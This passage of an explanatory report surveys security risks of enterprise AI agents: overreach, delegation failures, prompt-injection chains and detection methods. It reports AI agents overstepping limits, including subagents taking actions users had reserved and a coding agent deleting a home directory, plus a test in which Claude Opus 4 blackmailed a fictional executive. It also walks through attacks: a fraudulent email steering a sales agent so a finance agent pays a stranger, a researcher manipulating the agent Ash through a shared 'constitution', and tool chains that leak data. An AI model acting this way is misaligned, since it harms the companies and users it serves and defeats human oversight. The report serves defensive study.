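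The split between misuse and injection may also be less sharp than it looks. An agent that sends out a file because of a hidden instruction is also using a legitimate tool in a dangerous way. If the software doesn't detect the instruction, it may record the theft as tool misuse or not at all. The figures also don't weight findings by damage, and one injection that steals a customer database could do more harm than thousands of careless shortcuts.

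Other surveys, including EMA's, also suggest that overreach is common, but they have similar weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which Zenity commissioned, reports that agents often exceed their intended permissions in routine operation.

### Can written instructions restrain an agent?

When nobody is overseeing an agent, a company may hope that it will restrain itself. Pluto proposes giving every agent a plain-language statement of the organisation's values, which Pluto calls "morals". In one early case, a coding agent declined to loosen a merge-approval rule and referred the developer to the security team. Pluto hasn't published statistics on how often this works, and its cases rely on the agent's own account of why it refused.

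Zorz compares the idea with an older, deliberately artificial test by Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4, with a goal of its own, blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs. Adding three rules reduced this to 37%. Pluto advises companies to keep permission prompts on and to rely on fixed rules outside the model as the final barrier.

### Attackers or ordinary overreach?

Security teams disagree about which of these dangers to prioritize. Those who stress overreach point to how often it happens. In Pluto's findings, tool misuse outnumbered goal hijacking by more than 55 to 1, and most of the incidents in this section involved no attacker. Nandakumara argues that the biggest risk may be a system that "was never given meaningful limits in the first place", rather than one that breaks its rules.

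Those who consider attackers the main risk can point to severity. An agent that misunderstands a request does damage at random, and much of it will be trivial or easy to reverse. An attacker looks for the most valuable data, hides the theft, and reuses whatever works against other companies. The Drift theft put more than 700 organisations at risk in a single campaign, although it used stolen tokens rather than prompt injection. OWASP also still ranks prompt injection first.

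The disagreement depends largely on how much damage the average injection finding does compared with the average case of tool misuse, which nobody has measured. If Pluto's shares are right, the injection finding would have to do more than 55 times as much damage for the two to cause equal harm overall. A stolen database could quite possibly be that much worse than a deleted folder with a backup. Such a large gap is less plausible if most injections achieve little, or if overreach sometimes destroys a production system. Injection could also become more frequent as criminals learn what agents can reach.

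The answer affects which agents a company reviews first. If attackers are the main concern, it should start with agents that read text from outsiders and can send data out. If the main concern is overreach, an internal agent that can delete records without approval deserves attention even if outsiders can't send it text. The sales agent would rank near the top in both cases because it reads inbound email and runs unattended with an administrator's rights.

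For many agents, then, a company doesn't need to settle the dispute before acting. It can treat an agent as a possible insider, someone with valid access who might make a mistake or fall under an outsider's control. A bank similarly limits how much one employee can transfer, without first working out whether that employee is more likely to be careless, dishonest or deceived. Many companies already think of agents this way. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, a security vendor, in which insider risk from agents had appeared at 95% of their companies.

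The comparison with employees has limits. Fear of losing a job may make an employee hesitate before doing something forbidden, but an agent has no job to lose. An agent can also repeat an error hundreds of times in a morning, much faster than an employee usually would. Insider controls that depend on deterrence will therefore do little to restrain agents, while limits on access and a second person's approval still work.

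That speed also makes an agent hard to stop mid-task, because someone has to notice the problem while the task is still running. Pogorelec reports that detection and response took an average of 15 hours in the Trellix survey. Even the longest Claude Code turns that Anthropic measured would have ended many hours earlier.

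## How do permissions combine across several agents and platforms?

A company that reviews its agents one at a time can approve two that are dangerous together, because one agent may write something that the other reads and acts on, or approve access that the other then uses. A list of either agent's permissions won't show this link.

Suppose the company stops the sales agent from sending email, so that it can post only to an internal sales channel. The finance department then builds its own agent, which reads that channel, looks up customers' bank details and pays any refund the sales team has agreed. A fraud could run as follows:

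1. A stranger posing as a customer emails the sales team. The email thanks the company for agreeing to refund a deposit and gives a new account number.
2. The sales agent includes the refund and the account number in its Monday summary.
3. The finance agent reads the summary, finds an agreed refund and pays it.

Two agents that each comply with Meta's Rule of Two can violate it together. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change state or communicate externally. Suppose a sales agent reads untrusted email and private records but can write only to colleagues, while a finance agent sees private data and moves money but reads only an internal channel that outsiders can't post to. If the sales agent posts in that channel, the combined system has all three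 properties. A false email can then lead to a wrongful payment without containing any hidden instructions, because the finance agent may act on the sales agent's accurate summary of it.

Approvals can link agents too. Suppose another finance agent grants or refuses requests to open the commission records. If the sales agent writes those requests, a stranger's email to the sales agent could supply the reason for granting one. The finance agent's permissions still look harmless because it can't open the records itself.

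*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving delegation. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without adding that the user authorised only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and makes the payment. This is another confused deputy problem, but here the authority passes through several programs, and the last one can't determine where the request came from.

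### Least autonomy

Checking every pair of agents by hand soon becomes impractical. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to screen all the pairs using the agents' permissions. Least autonomy concerns the authority that could arise when an agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence, whereas least privilege concerns what an identity can access.

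The calculation starts with a tree of the company's systems. The root is the whole company, the branches are divisions and departments, and the leaves are individual resources, such as a chat channel or a payment ledger. To measure how far apart two different resources are, the security team finds their lowest common ancestor, which is the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit lies D levels below the root, then:

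distance = 2^-(2D+1)

Two resources that share only the root (D = 0) are 0.5 apart. If they belong to the same division (D = 1), the distance is 0.125, and each further shared level divides it by four. A resource's distance from itself is zero.

Parisel then multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. A resource that gives direct access to confidential data gets 1.75, while one that only controls approvals for such data gets 1.35. The same values apply when the main concern is tampering, and the factor reaches 2 when direct access raises both concerns. A resource inherits the labels of the units above it. If the two resources have different factors, Parisel uses the higher one.

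Sensitivity can at most double the score, while one level of the tree changes it fourfold. The most sensitive pair within a division (0.25) therefore scores lower than the least sensitive pair in different divisions (0.5).

Parisel's "compositional blast radius" measures how widely two actions are spread across the company, weighted by sensitivity. Security teams use "blast radius" more loosely, to mean how much damage or exposure could follow if one agent or identity went wrong.

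### From resources to agents

The next step is to draw an influence graph, in which an arc points from one agent to another that it could influence. An arc requires two things:

- The agents must meet. Either the first can write to a resource that the second can read, or the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as two-way, because even a reply to a delegated task can carry a prompt injection back.
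- The possible influence must be large enough. For agents that share a resource, the score is the largest blast radius between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that communicate directly, all their actions count. The score must reach a threshold, θ, which the company chooses.

Suppose the company puts the sales channel and support tickets in its customer division, and the bank details in its corporate division. The finance agent and a support agent both read the sales channel, and θ is 0.4.

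| Resources | Smallest unit containing both | D | Distance | Times 1.75 | Reaches 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales channel and bank details | The whole company | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | Yes |
| Sales channel and support tickets | The customer division | 1 | 0.125 | 0.219 | No |

The graph has an arc from the sales agent to the finance agent, but none from the sales agent to the support agent. If the finance agent stopped reading the channel and had no other link to the sales agent, the arc between them would disappear, even though the bank details would be just as far away.

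An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arcs. For the sales agent, this now includes paying refunds. Under least autonomy, no two actions in that set may have a blast radius above a second limit, which the company sets separately from θ. The company must also explicitly permit each arc.

Finally, no group of agents may contain any of three combinations. Parisel calls them collusion, although the agents don't have to intend anything:

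- Authorisation composition: an agent can approve something that lets a second agent use its access, and can also influence that second agent. For example, a finance agent might both release a payroll file and write the instructions that the payroll agent follows.
- Decision manipulation: an agent can influence whichever agent approves its access. The sales agent does this if it writes the reasons for its own requests.
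- Cross-domain exposure: one agent can influence another, and their effective autonomy covers two areas that the company's policy keeps apart, such as customer data and payments.

### How much the screening can show

The results depend heavily on the threshold θ. Parisel's example has ten agents and a θ of about 0.219, which gives four arcs. Two of the connected pairs form forbidden combinations, even though each agent stays within its individual limit. Raising θ to 0.4 would leave one arc and remove both findings without changing any agent's permissions. Parisel treats the value of θ as a policy choice and advises companies to record why they chose it.

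The shape of the tree matters just as much. If the company moved finance into the same division as sales, the score for the sales channel and the bank details would fall from 0.875 to 0.219. The arc would disappear, even though the refund fraud would still work the same way.

The formula for shared resources also has a gap, because it counts what the second agent can read but not what it can do. A finance agent that read only the sales channel and paid refunds to whatever account the summary named would score zero. The company could close this gap by listing the two agents as able to communicate directly, which would include the finance agent's power to pay in the calculation. The score doesn't depend on whether the sales agent reads email from strangers either, so reviewers have to add that information themselves.

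Parisel acknowledges other limits. The model puts reading a record and deleting it at the same distance from everything else, and it ignores timing and conditional approvals. An arc shows that influence is possible, but not that data has flowed. If most agents read from and post to one company-wide channel, the graph may link almost all of them and be of little help.

This theory comes from one author, who illustrates it with an invented example and has not tested it on a real company's agents. It seems most useful for choosing which pairs people should examine. For 200 agents with 50 permitted actions each, a computer can easily compare every pair of actions, but there could be about 100 million pairs, far too many for a person to review. It is harder to keep the tree, the sensitivity labels and the record of who approves what up to date.

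### Attack graphs and separation of duties

Attack graphs also trace paths with several steps, but each step has a stated precondition. For example, an attacker who controls a web server can take over the database behind it if the database lacks a certain patch. A complete path therefore describes an attack that should work. An arc in an influence graph is weaker evidence because it requires only a link and a high enough score, but the influence graph can reveal routes that involve no software flaw, such as the refund fraud. A company could use the influence graph to find suspicious pairs and then work out what an attacker would need at each step.

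Under role-based separation of duties, a company declares two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. The company can satisfy this rule by giving one role to a sales agent and the other to a finance agent. But the finance agent only acts as a check on the sales agent if it can confirm that a refund is genuine without relying on the sales agent.

The same problem affects approvals by several parties. *SARC* (2026) distinguishes "any-of" authority, where one qualified person's consent is enough, from "all-of" authority. A purchase that needs approval from the requester, the manager and the finance department is an all-of case. If agents represent all three and two of them accept what the first one wrote, the system records three approvals although only one agent has assessed the purchase.

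Separation of duties between two agents may break down because both run on the same model or rely on the same false document, whereas two employees usually have to conspire to defeat it.

### When agents delegate

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often one agent leads another beyond its authority. It set agents 600 simulated office tasks, with no attacker. In each task, the user asked for preparatory work and reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, one task was to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but to issue nothing until the user agreed. The tool for issuing payments was available throughout.

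A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, averaged over five models, and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. When supervisor agents handed work down to others, the rate rose to 11.7%. The rate was 2.7% with one layer of supervisors and 19.8% with three.

More than 70% of the cases in which the user's restriction was lost occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task for the others. The agent that had the payment tool might then receive the instruction to process the batch without the instruction to wait.

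Companies still have a reason to use supervisors, since supervised teams completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for the networks of equals. They also have a financial reason to let an expensive model direct cheaper ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol directing GPT-5.4 Nano. In the supervised arrangements, the mixed team took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol teams and about 9% for all-Nano teams, a result that testing either model alone would not have predicted. Sol often left out the restriction when it delegated, but in the all-Sol teams, the agents doing the work rarely took the reserved action anyway.

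The tasks were synthetic. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents, handoffs and tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause of the rise. The number of agents alone doesn't explain it, because networks with as many working agents stayed below 1%. In a real case with a similar structure, from July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to file access that the request had never authorised.

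A handoff between agents can lose the requester's identity as well as the restriction. *EAIR* (2026) sets up a test in which an employee assistant can search only a public directory and must ask a specialist agent for anything more. The specialist can read full records in HR, finance or security. If it doesn't receive the employee's identity, it can't reliably limit its answer to what that employee may see.

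Stopping a team of agents is also harder than stopping one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that delegates may keep running as orphaned agents after someone shuts down their supervisor. Withdrawing a permission halfway through a task therefore has to interrupt every agent using it, and checking permissions only at the start of the task is not enough.

### Leaks spread over ordinary steps

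On a supercomputer, many research projects share the same storage and scheduling software, and an agent commonly acts with its user's credentials. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes how a leak there could involve three agents. The first writes a file that steers the second, the second reads protected data, and the third sends that data to an approved language model service, as it does in its normal work. Each log shows a valid account taking a permitted action, so an investigator has to connect the three logs to see the leak. This is even harder if the agents share a service account.

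Li's paper sets out a research agenda and contains no measurements, but an experiment in *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) supports the general point. Several agents each held a piece of a protected record, and another agent could join the pieces and send the result to a forbidden destination. For example, if the secret access code is 1234, one agent can supply "12" and another "34", and a filter that looks for the complete code won't find it in either message.

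Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 prohibited uses, while checking the pieces together stopped all 480. Both methods allowed the same number of legitimate uses, 459 of 480.

The researchers designed the pieces to pass the separate checks, so the 86% failure rate doesn't measure how common such leaks are. When language models wrote the messages themselves from the pieces they received, the forbidden record was recovered in only 3 of 60 cases.

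Small steps can also add up to a decision that no component of a workflow had the authority to make. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a rule that sends any account with three or more material exceptions to a higher authority. In its example, an account has four such exceptions, and several components each remove one on their own judgement. One component, for instance, treats a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial because it is within a 5% tolerance. Only one exception remains, so the account is never escalated. Someone who reviewed any single step would find nothing wrong with it.

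### Twenty researchers and six live agents

Live agents with email and chat accounts can influence each other in less orderly ways. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of such agents. The six named agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, using either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5 as the model. They had email, persistent memory, unrestricted command-line access, and accounts on the chat service Discord.

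One researcher, who didn't own the agent Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, so it sent another agent a manipulative email. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It then shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible route to an agent they had not approached.

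Another researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to reply to each other's messages. The agents kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Contact between agents sometimes helped them guard against suspicious requests. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and Mira complied while Doug refused. Doug later warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira adopted a stricter policy.

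In a different test, the same two agents received an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected it, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. But they had checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the email had been true. Agreement between agents adds little assurance when they trust the same source.

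Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and they don't estimate how often. They were trying to cause trouble, and the agents had far more freedom than a careful company would allow. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the study provides less evidence about what agents do to each other when left alone.

### Is the interaction to blame?

A failure in a group of agents may not depend much on their interaction. To test this, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works, removing the link between the agents. If the failure remains, it is an ordinary single-agent weakness. Several failures in the two-week study are probably of this kind, such as agents handing a stranger their owner's email. The spread of the constitution to Jarvis is not, since it required a second agent. There is better evidence that the supervisor result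 in *MasDrift* is a group failure, because the same models with the same tools rarely overstepped when they worked alone.

The risk of deliberate misuse varies with the design of the system. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues gave harmful requests to single agents and to teams in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026). On browser tasks, a single agent running the older model GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful requests. An orchestrator with four specialists, each limited to one kind of browser action, completed 31%. The specialists saw only fragments such as "click this button", which gave them little reason to refuse.

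But an orchestrator with one general-purpose assistant completed only 5%, fewer than the single agent. Most of the team designs were more vulnerable than a single agent, and none was safest in every setting. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to risk, and a company would have to test the arrangement it plans to use.

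## How are risk patterns detected?

Detection starts with finding a company's agents and recording their properties, including what they can do. The security team then labels each agent's tools, works out which sequences of tool calls are possible, matches those sequences against rules, and monitors what the agent does at run time. Errors carry over from one step to the next, so no rule can flag an agent that is missing from the inventory.

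Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. A detector that flags every program on a computer has perfect recall and very poor precision.

### Finding the agents

An administrator can usually list the agents that employees have built on an official platform. Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find. An agent can be a script of a few dozen lines, with no installer to leave a record. The company's network equipment may record an encrypted connection to a model provider, but not which program opened it.

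*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents an open-source tool for detecting AI agents on Windows. The paper sorts agents into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, code editors built around AI, AI extensions for other editors, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, frameworks for building agents, home-made scripts, and supporting software such as MCP servers. An agent can leave six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files, and traces of past use. On the test computer, Claude Code left all six, while a home-made script left only a connection to a model provider and a running command shell.

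Those two traces are weak evidence of an agent, because many ordinary programs also hold a connection and run commands. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with "behavioural twins". One script contacts a model provider and runs commands. Its twin is the same script and behaves identically, but it contacts a public index of software packages instead, so it isn't an agent. A detector that looks only at the pattern of processes and connections has to flag both or neither.

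Agent Detector first identifies the service a program is connecting to, using a catalogue with 184 entries for AI services. It then checks whether the connecting program also runs commands. If it finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but does not block anything.

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs, three of which were twins. They repeated the test five times and compared the detector with three simpler rules. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the rule caught it in most runs.

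| What the rule looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| A script with a secure connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Any program with a secure connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates the detector's performance. They had corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on some of the same programs, and with only 12 agents, the true recall could be as low as 74%. They also scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, whereas a company would scan once an hour. When they scanned an agent that connects only occasionally at random moments, they found it in 15 of 40 scans. If a provider shares network infrastructure with other websites, the detector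 can name the service only while Windows stores the address lookup, for one to five minutes. The detector also missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds, and one inside a Linux virtual machine.

The sales agent could easily escape this kind of scan. If it runs on a vendor's cloud platform, it leaves nothing on the builder's laptop, and Canale and Soulis exclude such agents. If it runs on the laptop, it is active for only a few minutes on Monday morning, so a scan at another time could miss it. The company could instead list every application and token that has logged in to its mail system and customer database.

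### Recording what each agent can do

The inventory needs to include the properties that the rules will use, because the company can't tell whether a script is dangerous just from knowing that it communicates with a model.

| Property | Where the company can find it | The sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent's configuration and its MCP servers | Reads customer records, a shared drive and email; sends email; posts to chat |
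| Credentials | Permissions in each connected system | The builder's administrator rights |
| Autonomy | Schedule and approval settings | Runs on a timer without approval |
| Oversight | Review records, or asking the owner | Unknown until somebody asks |
| Documented purpose | The company's own records | A weekly summary of the sales pipeline |

Software can collect most of the information in the first three rows. Snyk's *Agent Scan* searches a computer for the configuration files of 13 well-known agent programs and lists the MCP servers and skills (packaged instructions for agents) that they use. In background mode, it repeats the scan at intervals and reports to a central console, where a security team can see the agents on many computers.

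To list a local MCP server's tools, Agent Scan has to start the server by running the command in its configuration file, so a scan can start a malicious server. Agent Scan prompts the operator for consent before starting each server, unless the operator turns this off, and Snyk recommends scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox, which is a sealed-off test environment. Agent Scan also sends the tools' names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, which a company may need to clear with its lawyers.

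Configuration files can be incomplete evidence too. Canale and Soulis note that many agent programs also read settings from project folders, which their detector doesn't scan. A file can show that approval is switched on, but not whether the user reads the requests before approving them.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025) proposed toxic flow analysis, a method for working out what an attacker could do by combining an agent's known tools. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that an attacker can use to do harm, even though each tool is harmless by itself.

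Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps. The software first builds a flow graph of possible tool call sequences and records how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then identifies and scores the sequences that would break security. It can work from configuration alone or add data from agents in use.

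Checking every combination of tools separately would soon become impractical, because the number doubles with each tool added. Five tools have 32 possible combinations, including the empty one, and 20 tools have more than a million. Labels make the search much smaller. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two rules in terms of them:

- A data leak flow needs an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink.
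- A destructive flow needs an untrusted content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money.

The first rule puts the lethal trifecta in a form that software can check, and the second covers some of the harmful actions that Meta's Rule of Two added. The following pseudocode expresses the data leak rule, with two additions. It accepts the first two tools in either order, because either order allows the theft, and it skips agents whose outgoing messages all need a person's approval.

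```
rule DATA_LEAK(agent):
    if a person approves every outgoing message:
        stop
    for each tool u labelled UNTRUSTED_SOURCE:
        for each tool p labelled PRIVATE_DATA:
            for each tool s labelled PUBLIC_SINK:
                if one session can run u and p, in either order, then s:
                    report (u, p, s)
```

To run the rule on the sales agent, the security team first labels its five tools.

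| Tool | Untrusted source | Private data | Public sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbound email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read customer records | No | Yes | No |
| Read the shared drive | No | Yes | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |
| Post to the company's chat | No | No | No |

Nobody approves the agent's messages, so the rule continues. It finds one untrusted source, three tools with private data and one sink, and reports 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 flows. In all three, a stranger's email steers the agent and the data leaves by email. The stolen data comes from the inbox in one flow, the customer records in another and the shared drive in the third.

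Suppose the team then learns that the shared drive also holds documents from customers. The drive becomes a second untrusted source, and the rule reports six flows. An attacker has one more way into the agent, but the agent isn't twice as dangerous. Removing the tool that sends email would still bring the number of flows to zero, so a long list of findings may need only one repair.

For a single agent like this one, the graph adds little. Every tool's result goes into the same context window, so almost any tool can follow any other, and the rule amounts to checking that all three labels are present. The graph matters more when ordinary software restricts the order of calls, as in Meta's one-way switch between capabilities, or when several agents pass work to each other, which the influence graph covers.

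The four-part pattern would need a longer rule, with conditions for autonomy, oversight and documented purpose. A scanner that reads only tool descriptions doesn't have the information to evaluate those conditions, so the company would have to supply that information from its inventory.

Invariant Labs' announcement gives no precision or recall for toxic flow analysis. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the technology consultancy's regular review of new techniques, called the method promising but still in its early stages and rated it "Assess".

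### A census of public MCP servers

Zhao and colleagues, who described the three phases of data theft through tools, also measured how common the necessary tools are. Their software, MCP-SEC, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers in three steps:

1. A language model read the descriptions of all the tools on a server and labelled those that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. These correspond to untrusted sources, private data and sinks.
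2. Three people reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.
3. The software had an agent in Cursor use each labelled tool, where possible on planted test data, and checked whether the tool did what its label implied. The reviewers then checked these results as well.

The analysis of descriptions identified 5,666 tools as potentially risky, and the live test confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools. Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data, and 190 could send data out. A few could do more than one of these.

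The model's first labels had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0% when measured against the reviewers' judgement. However, the reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The 4,604 unconfirmed tools aren't necessarily false alarms, because about 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated setups or didn't run reliably.

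Only two servers had confirmed tools for all three capabilities (reading outside text, accessing private data and sending data), although 370 (27.2%) had at least one. A review that checked each server separately for a complete chain would therefore pass almost all of them. The chain can form when a user installs several servers in the same host application. Outside text could be read by 128 servers, private data accessed by 155 and data sent by 96, which gives about 1.9 million ways to pick one of each. It is better to check the host's configuration, because it shows which servers a particular agent can combine.

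Zhao and colleagues built ten such chains from popular tools, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers, and attacked each one ten times with automatic execution enabled. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers concluded that a model is harder to steer through tools that have little to do with each other.

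The choice of model mattered even more. In a separate test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while most attempts against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. These models are no longer the newest, and the test used only three fixed prompts. Kurakin and colleagues found that an attacker who keeps adapting can eventually get past even robust models. A configuration scan is useful because its result doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

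### Analysing the tools' source code

A tool's description may leave out what its code can do. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with two tools. One runs commands but rejects dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. The other writes files. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a file and then ask the first tool to run that file. The tool runs it because it checks only the text of the request. Neither tool calls the other in the code, so an ordinary code analyser finds no connection between them.

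The SCAN-MCP software finds the code behind each tool on a server and uses a language model to assess, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the first could feed or enable the second. Fixed rules then discard implausible chains, keeping only those that start with untrusted input, end in an operation that can do damage, and contain no more than four tools. For each remaining chain, the model writes an example attack and predicts its effect.

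Zha and colleagues then tried to reproduce the reported attacks on a sample of 100 servers, and applied the same standard to other analysers.

| Analyser | Findings reported | Findings reproduced | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which matches fixed code patterns | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's model-based analyser | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| The same language model without SCAN-MCP | 126 | 64 | 51% |
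| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| SCAN-MCP without its evidence filters | 519 | 168 | 32% |

The last two rows show that the filters removed hundreds of reports that nobody could reproduce, but also 44 real flaws. SCAN-MCP missed others as well, including 43 single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. Its overall recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

SCAN-MCP was correct in 19 of its 20 reports of dangerous tool chains. None of the 19 attacks worked when the researchers ran only the last tool in each chain, which is good evidence that the danger came from combining the tools. Across a larger collection of 10,121 servers, the software reported 27,123 findings, 31% of them chains, but most of these remain unconfirmed.

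SCAN-MCP and MCP-SEC each miss risks that the other can detect. SCAN-MCP examines the code, but only one server at a time, so it would miss a chain that runs from Jira to a developer's files and out through a web request. A company would need to combine SCAN-MCP's findings with a scan of the host's configuration.

### Rules over whole action traces

Configuration analysis shows what an agent could do, but a security team needs the agent's trace to find out what it has done. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, with their inputs and results.

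A trace rule for the sales agent might raise an alarm if, in a single session, the agent reads a message from outside the company, opens the record of a customer with no open deal, and then emails an outside address. The agent has permission for each step, so checking each call separately would miss this. A trace rule would also have caught the coding agent that briefly switched off a project's branch protection. *PACE* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, AgentArmor, which turns a trace into a graph like those used in program analysis and checks the security properties of the data moving through it.

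*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in rules based only on the order of calls. The rules raise false alarms, because a research assistant that reads web pages and writes a report makes the same calls in the same order whether or not a page has manipulated it. They also miss attacks when the trace doesn't connect the source to its effect. Text on a web page may lead the agent to choose a different tool without appearing in the call. Or the agent may save a confidential forecast in its memory on Monday and put it in a report on Thursday, in a session whose trace doesn't show where the forecast came from.

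Cai and colleagues built an auditing program, NeuroTaint, for these cases. It tracks the source of each piece of content in a graph, including content the agent stores and retrieves later. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint compares the meaning of the outgoing text with earlier sources, so rewording doesn't hide a match. If it finds no match, it replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and uses a language model to assess whether the agent would still have made the call.

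NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5% on 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system, FIDES. The same researchers built NeuroTaint and wrote the scenarios, choosing kinds that it handles, so the gap is probably smaller on other scenarios. NeuroTaint works on finished traces, so it can show how a theft happened but can't prevent it.

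Precision may also be much higher in a test than in daily use, where attacks are rare. For example, if one session in 10,000 contains a theft, 100,000 sessions would contain about ten. A detector that catches 94% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### Information-flow labels

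A different approach labels data while the agent is running, so that software can check each call before it happens. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply this idea, borrowed from an older field of computer security, to AI agents. CaMeL derives the agent's plan from the user's request alone, as *PACE* describes, so text the agent reads later can supply data but can't add steps. FIDES gives data one label for confidentiality and another for integrity (how far the data can be trusted), and enforces both.

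In CaMeL, each value carries two labels, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes. One lists the sources that have influenced the value, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both, and only those who may read both values may read the result.

For the sales agent, the label on a stranger's email would list the stranger as the source and allow anyone to read it. The label on a customer record would list the database as the source and allow only sales staff to read it. A summary that draws on both would have both sources and be restricted to sales staff, so the software would let the agent post it to the sales channel but refuse to email it to an outside address.

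Labels could also stop the refund fraud, in which a finance agent paid money to an account number that a stranger had emailed to the sales team. The label would still identify the stranger as a source of the number, and a rule could require that payment details come only from the company's own records. This works only if the chat software keeps the label attached when it passes the number on. Otherwise, the finance agent receives a number that appears to come from a colleague.

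GitHub already uses part of this approach. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes labels for content, ranging from "merged", for code that has passed into a project's main version, down to "blocked". An agent that reviews code can be limited to merged content, so it never sees a stranger's comment. A GitHub-specific component assigns the labels, and a simpler one compares them with the agent's limits, so adding another system such as Jira requires only a new labelling component. GitHub's version tracks where confidential data goes but doesn't yet stop it from leaking. It also trusts everything from an approved account, even if an attacker has taken the account over.

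Labels cause false alarms because they tend to spread. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards may count as untrusted, including a summary that the email didn't affect. *Flowsh* (2026), which extends the approach to agents that run commands, measures this problem. When the system blocked every violation and couldn't ask a person for approval, agents completed 58.8% of office-type knowledge tasks, down from 88.2%, and 61.8% of tasks on a command-line benchmark, down from 67.8%. Another system, RTBAS (2025), asks the user when its automatic checks can't settle whether a call is safe, which brings back the problem of people approving out of habit.

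NeuroTaint and the label systems suit different purposes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that untrusted content can influence an agent to behave unsafely even when none of that content appears in the result. Strict labels assume influence wherever it is possible, so they block some work. NeuroTaint estimates whether influence occurred, so it interrupts nothing but can be wrong.

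### Comparing the tools used with the tools needed

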